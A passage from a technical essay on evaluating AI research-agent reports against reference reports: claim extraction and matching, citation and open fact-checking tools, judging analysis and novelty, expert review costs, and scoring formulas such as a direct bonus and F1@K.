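| Open precision | 50% | 93% |

Under closed precision, the early agent has 8 errors and the later one has 7, although they actually made 6 and 1. The later agent still scores higher, but its closed and open precision differ by 40 points, compared with 17 for the early agent. As false claims become rarer, a larger share of the claims that don't match the reference are true. Kochergin and Konovalov's result sets followed the same pattern.

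An agent that correctly reported all 20 findings would have a closed precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while one that reported only the reference's 10 would get 1.0 on both.

Relying on recall is less of a problem while agents still miss much of the reference. The LongCat system passed only about half of the criteria in *DeepResearch Bench II*, so recall still has plenty to measure. But as agents approach full recall, more of the differences between them will lie outside the reference, where recall can't detect them. More true findings also fall outside the reference as it ages, even if agents don't improve.

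The problem could stay small if better agents mostly find the same sources as the reference's author. They would then add few true findings, just as removing one family's documents changed no rankings on the fourth search collection. Better agents could also add facts that are true but irrelevant, and ignoring those would be correct. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to collect additions from real reports and check whether each is true and relevant. None of the studies above did this, so they give good reason to expect true additions but no reliable estimate of how many.

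## Checking whether an added claim is true

Report B adds four true claims and one false one, so a scorer who wants to credit only the true ones has to find and check all five. Language models can find them by splitting both reports into separate claims, matching the candidate's claims to the reference's, setting aside the restatements, and sorting the rest into new claims and claims that conflict with the reference. A mistake at any of these steps changes what the scorer checks.

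### Splitting a report into claims

The sentence "The method cut costs by a third and became standard in 2024" contains two claims, and checking either one requires knowing which method it refers to. An extractor, usually a language model, rewrites such sentences as claims that each contain one fact and make sense on their own. *Peerify* (2026), which verifies claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, also removes near-duplicates, rhetorical questions and speculation.

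*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares pairs of research reports, has the extractor merge similar claims only if they have the same meaning and scope. The extractor also has to attach conditions that appear elsewhere in the report, such as a note on how a table's figures were measured, because a true claim can look false without them.

Extractors also miss claims. In the *Peerify* tests, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.915, compared with 0.707 for the small open model Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.889, which implies a recall of about 0.59, so it missed roughly four claims in ten. The researchers used it anyway, partly because sending so much text to a commercial model would have been expensive.

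Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested claim extractors for *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level research reports. They used two reports from which people had already extracted 728 claims. In the setting they adopted, GPT-5-mini covered 91% of these claims. It produced 5.2 claims per paragraph, while people produced 7.2, so some of its claims probably combined several facts.

If the extractor misses a claim in the candidate report, the candidate gets no credit for it. If it misses a claim in the reference, any candidate that makes the same claim seems to have added it.

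### How matching errors create false additions

The matcher compares each claim in the candidate with the claims in the reference. A matching claim is a restatement, which counts towards recall and needs no further check. Any other claim is an apparent addition.

Even a good matcher can leave many restatements in the list of added claims. Suppose a report has 50 claims, of which 40 restate the reference and 10 are new. If the matcher misses 10% of the restatements because they are worded differently, the list has 14 claims, and 4 of them (29%) aren't new. Checking the list against outside evidence won't fix this, because most restatements are true. The report loses recall for four findings that it contains, and may also get credit for discovering them.

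The extractor can cause the same problem by splitting sentences inconsistently. In the TikTok example, a reference might have a single claim that ByteDance signed a deal in mid-December 2025 for a US joint venture in which it would keep 19.9%. The extractor might split the same sentence in the candidate into three claims: the deal, the date and the share. If the matcher pairs only one with the reference, the other two wrongly count as additions. A scorer could avoid many of these errors by checking each apparent addition against the full text of the reference before accepting it as new.

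A matcher that is too lenient can pair claims that are worded almost identically but contradict each other, such as "the deadline is January 23, 2026" and "the deadline is January 19, 2025". A correction to the reference would then count as agreement with it.

It is hard to say how common these errors are. Han and colleagues measured extraction and checking, but neither their method nor the claim checks in *CompareDR* include matching against a reference report.

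### New claims and conflicting claims

The remaining claims need sorting by whether they conflict with the reference. For those that do, the checker should look at the evidence for the reference's claim as well as the candidate's.

In many apparent conflicts, both claims are correct. The two TikTok deadlines were correct at different times, and two studies can report different results because they measured different things. Wu and colleagues therefore instruct the checker to consider dates, scales and denominators, and not to treat results from different conditions as a contradiction.

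A medical example shows how difficult this can be. Huang and colleagues tested their fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, on a claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. An existing benchmark labels the claim as true because of a study that found no increase. DeepFact-Eval rejected it, citing newer studies with longer follow-up that reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. But cardiovascular disease includes conditions such as high blood pressure, which are not the serious events in the claim. The newer studies may well limit what we should conclude from the older one, but they don't clearly contradict it.

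### Does the cited page support the claim?

A checker can check whether the page the report cites supports the claim, and whether wider evidence shows that the claim is true. The citation check takes much less work because the report already names the page to read.

It can be difficult to work out which page to check, because writers rarely repeat a citation after every sentence. Han and colleagues found that only 62.5% of the claims that should have an outside source had a citation of their own. When a claim has none, they look for the source earlier in the report, which they call back-tracking.

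In their example, a report on solar cells has these four sentences, with a citation after the first:

- Multi-junction cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories.
- The increase comes from layering different semiconductor materials.
- The higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need.
- The new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane.

A language model identifies which earlier sentence each uncited claim depends on. The claims about layering and land both depend on the first sentence, so they inherit its citation. The hurricane claim doesn't depend on anything that has a source, so it remains uncited.

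The checker still has to find support for the claim on the page that an inherited citation points to, and a study of laboratory efficiency might well contain nothing about land. This limits the harm if back-tracking picks the wrong sentence, because the wrong page usually won't support the claim. But a true claim can then fail just because the checker read the wrong page.

Back-tracking raises the share of such claims that the checker can assess from 62.5% to about 91%. On 131 claims without their own citation, about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct. A simpler method, which collects every citation in the nearby sentences, found up to 93% of the correct citations but also many irrelevant ones.

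The hurricane claim has no source, so it never reaches the checker. It lowers the report's score for evidence coverage but not its factuality score, which covers only claims with a source. This isn't enough for crediting additions, because an addition without a citation needs some other check to show whether it is true.

The citation check makes mistakes. Two people compared 100 claims that had recovered or explicit citations with their sources, and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The other 13 were presumably claims whose page wouldn't open, which have their own label. The automatic checker that Han and colleagues chose had an accuracy of 77.0%, which corresponds to 67 of the 87 claims, whereas accepting every claim would have been right for 94% of them. Since only 5 claims were unsupported, at least 15 of the checker's 20 errors must have been failures to accept a supported claim.

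The main reason for using this checker was its low cost, 95 cents per thousand claims. It saves money by reading only the two passages of the page that look most relevant, each about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Giving it four passages raised accuracy to 79.3% and cost about a third more. Its accuracy was higher, at 88.5%, on a version of the test with deliberately altered claims, so it seems more reliable at catching wrong numbers and reversed meanings than at finding support.

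*RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking citations in scientific manuscripts, normally has a model read the full text of the cited paper. It labels claims "partially supported" when they overstate the paper's result or apply it too broadly. This label is useful for checking added claims, because an exaggerated finding may still contain something true that the reference report lacks.

### When the checker can't get the source

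The checker may be unable to read a page because it is behind a paywall, blocks automated visitors, or no longer exists. For these cases, Wu and colleagues instruct the checker that "failed acquisition is not contradiction." If it can't obtain enough evidence, it returns "insufficient material", and the judge has to rely on whatever else is available.

An added claim should not lose credit just because the checker can't open the page it cites. Being unable to open a page is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true. If it counted against the claim, a report would lose credit for citing a subscription journal instead of a free blog that repeats the same finding.

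*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) uses a much stricter rule. Its checker labels a web document as misinformation if neither the model's memory nor a web search corroborates the document's central claim. This is reasonable when the main worry is fabricated documents, but applied to added claims, it would reject a true finding that appears in only one paper if the checker can't open that paper.

The rule is also hard to enforce. When Wu and colleagues reviewed their results, they found that inaccessible sources had sometimes lowered scores despite the instructions. Han and colleagues have a separate label for pages that can't be opened, but their formula for factuality divides by all the claims that need a source, so as written it lowers the score for an unopened page just as it does for an unsupported claim.

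### Supported by the page, but false

A claim can be true or false whether or not its citation supports it, so Wu and colleagues require separate verdicts on the citation and the claim. The checker first reads the cited pages and decides whether they support the claim. It may then search for other evidence about whether the claim is true, but this evidence can't change the verdict on the citation.

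One of their cases is a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine. The report gave two temperature ranges for a machine called a spinning cone column and stated that the process recovered the aroma completely. The study it cited was about GoLo, a different technology that works under different conditions. The citation therefore failed, and the report's score on one evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. The description might still be accurate, but the study doesn't show that.

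Ben Avraham and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the citation is good and the claim is false. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a web page that supported it. In one pair, the true claim was that illegal activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transactions, and the false claim was that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The source for the false claim was a 2019 study that does give this figure.

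One experiment started with 15 true claims and replaced a growing share of them with their false partners. At each level, the researchers scored the set with the citation check from *DeepResearch Bench* and with their own check, which searches for evidence beyond the cited page. The citation score stayed at about 100%, even when every claim was false. The score from the researchers' own check fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

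The citation check worked as its designers intended, since every cited page supported its claim. However, the score does not measure whether the claims are true. If a scorer credited additions whenever the cited pages supported them, a report could earn full credit for repeating errors from the web.

The test was fairly easy for the open check, though. Most of the false claims are well-known myths that many web pages refute, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, that the Moon landings were staged, or that the Earth is flat. A wrong figure from an obscure engineering paper would be much harder to catch. At least one "false" claim is debatable, since it says only that electric cars *may* increase emissions because of the mining for their batteries. The test shows that an open check can catch errors that a citation check is bound to miss, but it doesn't measure how many errors an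 open check would catch in real additions.

Results for real reports suggest that the two checks often disagree. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source research agents on both. Their citation score combines how often claims have citations with how often the citations support them.

| Agent | Open factuality check | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 58.2 | 4.8 |
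| Tongyi Deep Research | 55.1 | 1.0 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The agent with the best citation score had the lowest factuality. The other two rarely cited a source for a specific claim, so crediting only additions with valid citations would have excluded nearly everything true in their reports.

### How an open check works

The open check by Ben Avraham and colleagues first extracts the 30 claims that matter most to the question. A scorer interested in additions could give it the list of additions instead.

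For each claim, a model writes several search queries that leave out the claim's answer. To check whether inflation fell to 2%, for example, it searches for "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%". A search for the claim itself would mostly find pages that repeat it, even when it is wrong.

The model then goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it. A judge reads both sets and labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

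(supported + 0.5 × partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + contradicted).

This formula excludes unverifiable claims. If 15 of the 30 claims are supported, 4 are partially supported, 3 are contradicted and 8 are unverifiable, the score is 17 ÷ 22, or 77%. Counting unverifiable claims as errors would lower it to 17 ÷ 30, or 57%.

Leaving out claims that the search could neither confirm nor refute protects true findings, but also invented ones that are too obscure to refute. This seems acceptable when deciding penalties, because it is unfair to punish a claim without evidence against it. But a reward requires evidence for the claim, so an unverifiable addition shouldn't count as a verified one.

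A checker can also catch findings from outside the period a question sets. One task used by Wu and colleagues was limited to research from before May 2024. A report cited a study on housing and health and gave only its year, 2024, but the checker found that the journal had published it in September.

### How DeepFact-Eval checks a claim

Research reports are harder to check than trivia because the evidence is often deep inside a long document. Huang and colleagues designed DeepFact-Eval for such claims. It works on one sentence at a time, in these steps:

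1. It reads the whole report to find out what the sentence refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different angles.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a cheaper model summarizes each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can search once more before it gives a verdict and its reasons.

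The follow-up questions are the main difference from an ordinary search agent. A summary of the GoLo study might mention only a low-temperature method for removing alcohol from wine. That would seem to support the claim about spinning cone columns until somebody asked which machine the study used.

The possible verdicts are supported, inconclusive and contradictory. A sentence is supported only if there is evidence for every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. One unsupported detail makes the whole sentence inconclusive.

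### Comparing the checkers

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with other checkers on 621 sentences from 15 research reports, including 120 sentences with inserted errors. They classed both inconclusive and contradictory claims as "unsupported".

SAFE is an older checker that breaks a text into single facts, searches Google for each one and judges it from the search result snippets. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that the researchers adapted to check claims.

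| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Supported claims accepted (recall) | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | about 20% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | about 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | about 25% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | about 44% | $0.21 |

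Precision here is the share of accepted claims that are supported. The paper doesn't report the share of unsupported claims that were accepted, but we can calculate it from accuracy, precision and recall. The same calculation shows that about 61% of the test claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have had an accuracy of about 61%, which is higher than SAFE's.

SAFE rejects most true claims, while GPT-Researcher accepts almost all claims, including nearly four in five unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval accepts more than twice as many supported claims as SAFE and only slightly more unsupported ones. If these rates held for Report B, we would expect SAFE to accept one or two of the report's four true additions and DeepFact-Eval to accept three or four.

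These results come from GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% and its recall to 91.9%.

### Why snippets fail for new findings

A search snippet of a few lines can confirm when a company was founded, but support for a claim in a research report is often spread over a paper's methods, tables and discussion. If no snippet contains the evidence, a checker such as SAFE usually labels the claim as unsupported, in effect treating the failed search as evidence against it.

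A checker that relies on search snippets will probably find support for a well-known fact, because many web pages repeat it. A recent or specialized finding may appear in only one paper, so the checker is most likely to reject it. These are also the findings that a reference is most likely to lack, which makes snippets a poor way to check additions.

Agents that read more widely make the opposite mistake of accepting a document on the right topic as support for a claim, without noticing that it covers a different population, method or period.

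This test may understate SAFE's recall. SAFE judges single facts, but the test required a verdict on each sentence, so the researchers rejected a sentence if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If a true sentence contained three facts and SAFE accepted each of them 74% of the time, independently, it would accept all three only 41% of the time. A scorer who credits facts separately might get better results from SAFE than those in the table.

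The test may also favor DeepFact-Eval. The labels came from Audit-then-Score, a procedure in which experts revised their own verdicts after reading those of AI checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. The experts didn't just copy the checkers' verdicts, but DeepFact-Eval's arguments and search results helped shape the labels it was later scored against.

Results on other benchmarks are more independent. DeepFact-Eval matched the existing labels on 84.6% of the claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82% of those in Factcheck-Bench, which uses answers written by language models. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, it matched only 55%. Experts reviewed 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

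Those 28 cases are good evidence that many ExpertQA labels are wrong. But the researchers rechecked only the claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the benchmark disagreed. If both were wrong about a claim, nobody looked at it again, so this kind of review can raise the checker's estimated accuracy but not lower it.

### What checking costs

If a developer scores 16 rollouts on the same question and each contains 20 added claims, there are 320 claims to check. Checking them with DeepFact-Eval at $1.16 each would cost about $371. For a training run with 1,000 questions, these checks alone would cost about $371,000.

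DeepFact-Eval is expensive because of how much text it reads. It processes an average of about 517,000 tokens per claim, or about 165 million for all 320. The dollar figures use OpenAI's December 2025 prices, so they will go out of date faster than the token counts.

Checking related claims together is cheaper because they can share documents. In groups of ten, the cost falls to $0.21 per claim, or about $67 for the question. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, which is reasonable for overall accuracy. But recall hardly changes, so nearly all of the loss comes from accepting more unsupported claims. If 100 of the 320 additions were unsupported, the checker would accept about 44 of them instead of about 25. This increase matters a lot if the policy earns a reward for every addition that passes.

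Running the citation check by Han and colleagues on all 320 claims would cost about 30 cents. The test with false claims shows that it can't replace the open check, but a developer can use it to find additions that even their own cited sources don't support.

During training, a developer can also save money by checking each distinct claim only once, since sixteen reports on one question will probably share many of their additions. If the 320 additions contained 80 distinct claims, the full check would cost $93 instead of $371. This again depends on the matcher, because if it merges two claims that differ in an important detail, both will get the same verdict.

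A developer could also check only the claims that might change the result. Wu and colleagues do this, and their method agreed with a human reviewer about which of two reports was better in 69 of 80 pairs, with or without feedback from the checks. That isn't a strong argument against checking, because the reviewer was judging overall quality, and a single false claim may not change which report is better. A false claim still matters when the scorer has to decide whether to credit it.

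### Findings that need an experiment

All of these methods look for published evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers work like literature reviewers and can't run experiments or simulations. If an agent reports a result that nobody has published, a search can find related work and perhaps show that the result is plausible or surprising, but it can't confirm it.

If an agent runs its own experiments, its claims can be partly checked against its records. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, requires the agent to link each claim to its evidence, such as a line in the experiment's log. A checker then compares the number in the report with the number in the log, allowing for rounding and differences in units, and drops any claim without a source.

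Checking a claim against the log catches invented and miscopied results, but not a badly designed experiment, a bug in the code or a chance result, because the log would contain the same wrong number. To find those errors, somebody has to examine the experiment and usually run it again.

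## Judging analysis that goes beyond the reference

A fact-check can't show that a candidate report analyzes the evidence better than the reference does, because both reports may contain the same facts and the candidate's only advantage may be how it combines them.

Suppose a town makes its buses free for a year, and two reports on the experiment contain these facts:

- Bus trips rose by 40%.
- Car traffic in the town fell by 5%.
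- Fuel prices rose by a quarter.
- Car traffic also fell by 5% in a similar town nearby, which kept its bus fares.

The reference report concludes that free buses reduced car traffic. The candidate concludes that they probably didn't, because traffic fell just as much in a town without them, and that fuel prices are a more likely cause. The candidate has the better argument, but if nobody has published this comparison, no web page will confirm it. Closed precision would count the candidate's conclusion as an error.

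The candidate could still be wrong. Its argument assumes that traffic in the two towns would have changed by the same amount if neither had made its buses free. If the second town opened a railway line that year, the comparison fails. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the link between evidence and a claim, and *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to judge the logic of research reports. The paper notes that no universal standard sets how much evidence is enough or which steps a report must spell out. For example, an economist might want twenty towns in a comparison where a town council might accept two.

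### Criteria written for the reports at hand

Zhao and colleagues have a model read the question and both reports before it writes the criteria. For each of eight aspects of logic, the model writes a specific question for the judge, points to the relevant passages, and gives examples of good and bad reasoning. Because the model has read the candidate report, it can write a criterion about an argument that no reference contains, such as the comparison of the two towns.

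Without criteria, human annotators agreed on which report had the better logic in 70% of comparisons. General definitions of the eight aspects raised this to 79%, and tailored criteria to 82%. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were right, because people who follow the same criteria will agree more often even if the criteria miss the best argument.

Model judges did somewhat worse. GPT-5 picked the same report as the human majority, regardless of which report came first, in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the source of the questions. A smaller model trained for the task did so in 73% to 75% of pairs.

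The researchers also inserted logical defects into reports to test whether judges would detect them. OpenAI's o3 tended to miss broken warrants, and the researchers suggest that it fills in the missing steps itself. A judge that does this may credit a report with an argument that the report doesn't make. Lengthening a report without changing its logic was the most reliable way to win a judge's preference.

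These criteria cover only the logic inside a report. A judge using them can notice that the candidate gives no justification for its comparison of the towns, but it can't find out about the railway line.

### How DREAM checks reasoning

Ben Avraham and colleagues include a reasoning metric in *DREAM* that does use outside sources. It works in four steps:

1. An agent researches the question and writes several probing questions that a good report should be able to answer.
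2. For each probing question, the agent writes a plan. The plan states which reasoning to extract from the report, what evidence to look up independently, and how to compare the two.
3. A second agent follows the plan, searching the web, research papers or code where necessary.
4. The second agent starts from 10 points and deducts some for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores.

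A probing question for the bus reports might be whether anything else could explain the fall in traffic. The plan would be to extract each report's explanation, look up fuel prices and traffic in nearby towns, and check whether the explanation fits that data. The reference would lose points for ignoring the second town. The candidate might also lose some if the agent found the railway line.

Human annotators gave the plans 0.99 out of 1 for soundness. They gave the probing questions only 0.80 for verifiability (whether evidence or clear logic could settle the answer). Questions from a model that did no research scored much lower, at 0.51.

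This metric doesn't use a reference, so it doesn't penalize a report for disagreeing with one. But the first agent writes its questions without seeing the report, so they may miss an argument it didn't anticipate. And since the second agent only deducts points, a sound but ordinary argument can get the same 10 as a brilliant one.

### A test with flawed reasoning

To test the metric, Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 10 questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. A research agent wrote two reports on each question from the same source material. One had sound reasoning, while the other was just as fluent but contained deliberate flaws, including circular arguments, false equivalences, cherry-picked evidence and unsupported causal claims.

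On average, the flawed reports scored about 40% lower than the sound ones under the reasoning metric and about 9% lower under RACE. Several flawed reports scored higher under RACE than the sound report on the same question.

Part of the gap between 40% and 9% comes from the RACE formula. If a sound report and the reference both have 8 out of 10, the report's mark must fall by 17%, to about 6.7, before its final score falls by 9%. RACE also gives marks for readability, which the flaws hardly affected. Neither point explains why some flawed reports scored higher.

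The test favors the reasoning metric because the researchers inserted the same kinds of flaws that the metric deducts points for. It's also small, and it measures only whether a score falls when reasoning gets worse. To credit better analysis, the score must also rise when a report improves on a sound argument, which the researchers didn't test.

### Judging novelty with and without the reference

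Analysis can also be valuable because it isn't obvious. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested whether language models can recognize when an idea isn't obvious. It used research questions instead of whole reports, since judging a question doesn't require judging a method or its results.

In one study, models reconstructed the questions pursued in 746 computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and whether it addressed a gap in the earlier work.

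The judges first scored each question alone, then scored the authors' question and the five generated ones together. A model won if both judges gave at least one of its five questions a higher score than the authors' question. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness:

| | Scored alone | Scored together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 wins | 27.2% | 49.1% |
| Ties | 59.1% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 loses | 13.7% | 14.1% |

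Showing the judges the reference changed the verdicts, mostly by turning ties into wins for GPT-5.5. For the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, wins rose from 15.5% to 20.4% and losses from 44.3% to 51.9%.

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that comparison amplifies the judges' preference for generated questions. The rule for winning makes this hard to establish, because a model wins if any of its five questions beats the authors' one. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, the model would win five times out of six.

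The comparison with human experts is better evidence. In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. One expert found the authors' question less obvious in 78% of cases, and the other did in 56%. In the same cases, Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek preferred it 52% of the time. Choosing the best of five may have inflated Gemini's and DeepSeek's figures, but it can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions.

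The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too close to the earlier papers. When the researchers asked the judges about this, Gemini rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. A more specific criterion therefore brought the judges' overall preference into line with the experts'.

It helped much less with individual questions. The first expert's choices matched the judges' new verdicts in 72% and 76% of cases, which the researchers describe as strong agreement. But the expert and the judges now mostly chose the authors' question, so they would have agreed in about 66% and 71% of cases even if their choices were unrelated. The second expert agreed with the judges no more often than unrelated choices would have.

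Judges were also instructed to assess novelty only against the supplied papers, so a question already answered elsewhere could count as new. The same can happen when a judge compares a candidate with a single reference, since an argument missing from the reference may be common in the field.

### How well models rank whole reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* tests judges on complete reports. Each of its 331 sets contains two to four reports of similar length on the same question. It tests 19 models, including general language models and specialized reward models, which learn from human preferences to give a text a single score.

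| | Best of two | Best of three | All four in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 60.6% |
| Best specialized reward model overall | 66.3% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 4% |

The models tested are old by now, but the general language models clearly beat the specialized ones at picking the best report. Scoring reports one at a time lowered the language models' accuracy on pairs by about 25 points on average, largely because so many reports got an 80 or an 85. Even in direct comparisons, reordering the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points.

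The labels limit what we can learn from these figures about additions. The "better" report is the one with the higher RACE score for questions from *DeepResearch Bench*, and the one that covers more of an expert-written rubric for the rest. Three PhD-level annotators also ranked the reports independently, and the researchers discarded sets where the human assessment completely contradicted the label. But the annotators based their rankings on the same rubrics. A judge can therefore lose accuracy here by rewarding a good argument that RACE or the rubric doesn't credit.

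One question was whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation, which means learning from a larger model's output. The report labeled as better explains why distillation is more effective and covers 10 of the rubric's 18 weighted points. The other report covers only 6, but it has newer sources and measured results from reinforcement learning. Three judges preferred the second report, and their verdicts all count as errors in the benchmark.

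The researchers examined 52 such errors by hand and attributed 63.5% of them to judges using criteria that weren't in the rubric. Some of these verdicts may have been poor, but in others the judges may have rewarded something useful that the rubric left out.

Judges can also reject an addition because they don't know enough. Two reports on Chinese cinema correctly gave the record box office of the film *Ne Zha 2* as 15.4 billion yuan. Two judges misread the Chinese unit, multiplied the figure by ten and called it fabricated, but only in one of the reports.

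### Leaving the judgment to experts

An expert can recognize a new argument even if no criterion describes it, and may know about the railway line. This is the main reason to leave such judgments to people.

Having experts read the reports isn't necessarily more expensive than checking every fact. Hwang and colleagues paid experts an average of $31 an hour, and comparing three reports took them 45 to 50 minutes, so each report cost about $8. At that rate, reading all 16,000 reports from a training run with 1,000 questions and 16 rollouts each would cost about $130,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $371,000 for running DeepFact-Eval on every addition. Doctors or lawyers would cost more. The reading would also take over 4,000 hours, and it would be hard to hold up a training run for it.

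Experts also disagree with each other, which is a more basic problem. The experts in that study gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs. Counting a pair as half an agreement when just one expert declared a tie raises this to 83%. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citations.

Agreement seems to be even lower for individual insights. In *Insights Generator* (2026), 12 experts rated 23 findings about why AI agents failed. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *AnalysisBank* (2026), two annotators ranked sets of three financial reports by insight and agreed on the middle-ranked report only 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

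A model judge may be about as useful as one more expert, since experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 58% of comparisons between AI-written research reports, while GPT-5.5 matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs of reports. Ten pairs is a very small sample, but the result suggests that poor judgment of novelty doesn't extend to every aspect of quality.

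Model judges may have the most trouble imitating the specialists who could best recognize a new argument. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare pairs of answers. A model judge agreed with the experts on 57% of 75 pairs when the experts had written the questions about their own research, and on 65% of 60 pairs when the questions were only in or near their field. With so few pairs, this difference could be chance.

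A cheaper option is to have experts review a model's verdicts. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and found 97.5% of them reasonable. But a verdict can seem reasonable even if the reader would have reached a different one alone. When Hwang's experts reviewed their disagreements with the judge about which paragraphs were relevant, they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time after reading the judge's reasons. To test whether a judge recognizes good analysis, researchers should therefore collect the experts' verdicts before showing them the judge's.

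Evaluators can sometimes test findings by acting on them instead of asking for opinions. The 12 experts in *Insights Generator* gave findings from two systems almost identical average ratings, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The researchers then gave each system's reports to people who were trying to fix the failing agents, without saying which system had written them. People using one system's reports improved the agents' results by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the other's. The bus reports allow a similar test if the town brings back fares and counts the cars. Many research questions can't be tested this way because nobody can act on the answer and measure what happens.

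## Turning verified additions into a score

Suppose the checks work perfectly, so the scorer knows that Report B makes four true additions and one false one. The scorer still has to decide how much they are worth.

The smallest change to the F1 formula is to replace closed precision with open precision. Nine of B's 10 claims are true, so its open precision is 0.9, while its recall stays at 0.625.

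| F1 using | Report A | Report B | B without its additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed precision | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Open precision | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

This removes most of the penalty, but B still scores far below A and would score higher, at 0.77, without its five additions. Removing only the false one would also give 0.77. The four true additions add nothing to the score, because recall doesn't count them and B's other claims are already all true.

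True additions can raise the score only by offsetting errors. If B contained its false addition but not its four true ones, its open precision would be 5 ÷ 6 and its F1 would be 0.71. The true additions raise its F1 to 0.74, but any four true statements would do the same, even irrelevant ones like "Paris is in France."

### A direct bonus

A scorer who wants additions to count has to pay for them. The simplest way is to give each true addition a credit of c and each false one a penalty of f, where a reference finding is worth 1:

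score = (reference findings present + c × true additions − f × false additions) ÷ reference findings.

Report A still gets 7 ÷ 8. Report B gets (5 + 4c − f) ÷ 8, so it matches A when 4c − f = 2. If a false claim loses as many points as a reference finding earns (f = 1), each true addition must be worth 0.75 for B to match A. With no penalty, 0.5 is enough, and with f = 2, each addition must be worth as much as a reference finding.

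One reason to keep c below 1 is that an expert chose the reference's findings because they seemed important, while an addition has only passed a check that it is true.

The two numbers also determine how sure an agent should be before it includes a claim. If a claim is true with probability p, including it changes the numerator by pc − (1 − p)f on average. This is positive when p is greater than f ÷ (c + f). With c = 0.75 and f = 1, a claim is worth including if it is more than 57% likely to be true. If c drops to 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%. With no penalty, every claim is worth including, however unlikely, because the checker might accept it by mistake.

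Checkers make such mistakes. DeepFact-Eval accepted about 88% of supported claims and 25% of unsupported ones. If the scorer counts every rejected claim as false, then with c = 0.75 and f = 1, a true addition is worth 0.54 on average, and B's expected score is about 0.83 instead of 0.875. c would have to be about 0.85 for B's expected score to equal A's again.

A more serious problem is that the bonus has no limit. A report with five reference findings can overtake Report A by adding only three true but trivial findings at 0.75 each, and adding more would raise its score further.

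### F1@K

People who score long factual answers without a reference met this problem earlier. LongFact, a set of questions published in 2024 together with the SAFE checker, uses a measure called F1@K. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it for their own factuality score. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are true,

precision = S ÷ T, and recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1.

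K is the number of true claims an answer needs for full recall. True claims beyond K don't raise recall, which limits the reward for length. *FactAlign* (2024), which used the same kind of score for training, describes it as less exploitable than precision alone, on which an answer can score perfectly by making one safe statement.

F1@K treats a reference finding and a true addition alike. Report A has 7 true claims and Report B has 9, so the scores depend on K:

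| | K = 7 | K = 8 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Report B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

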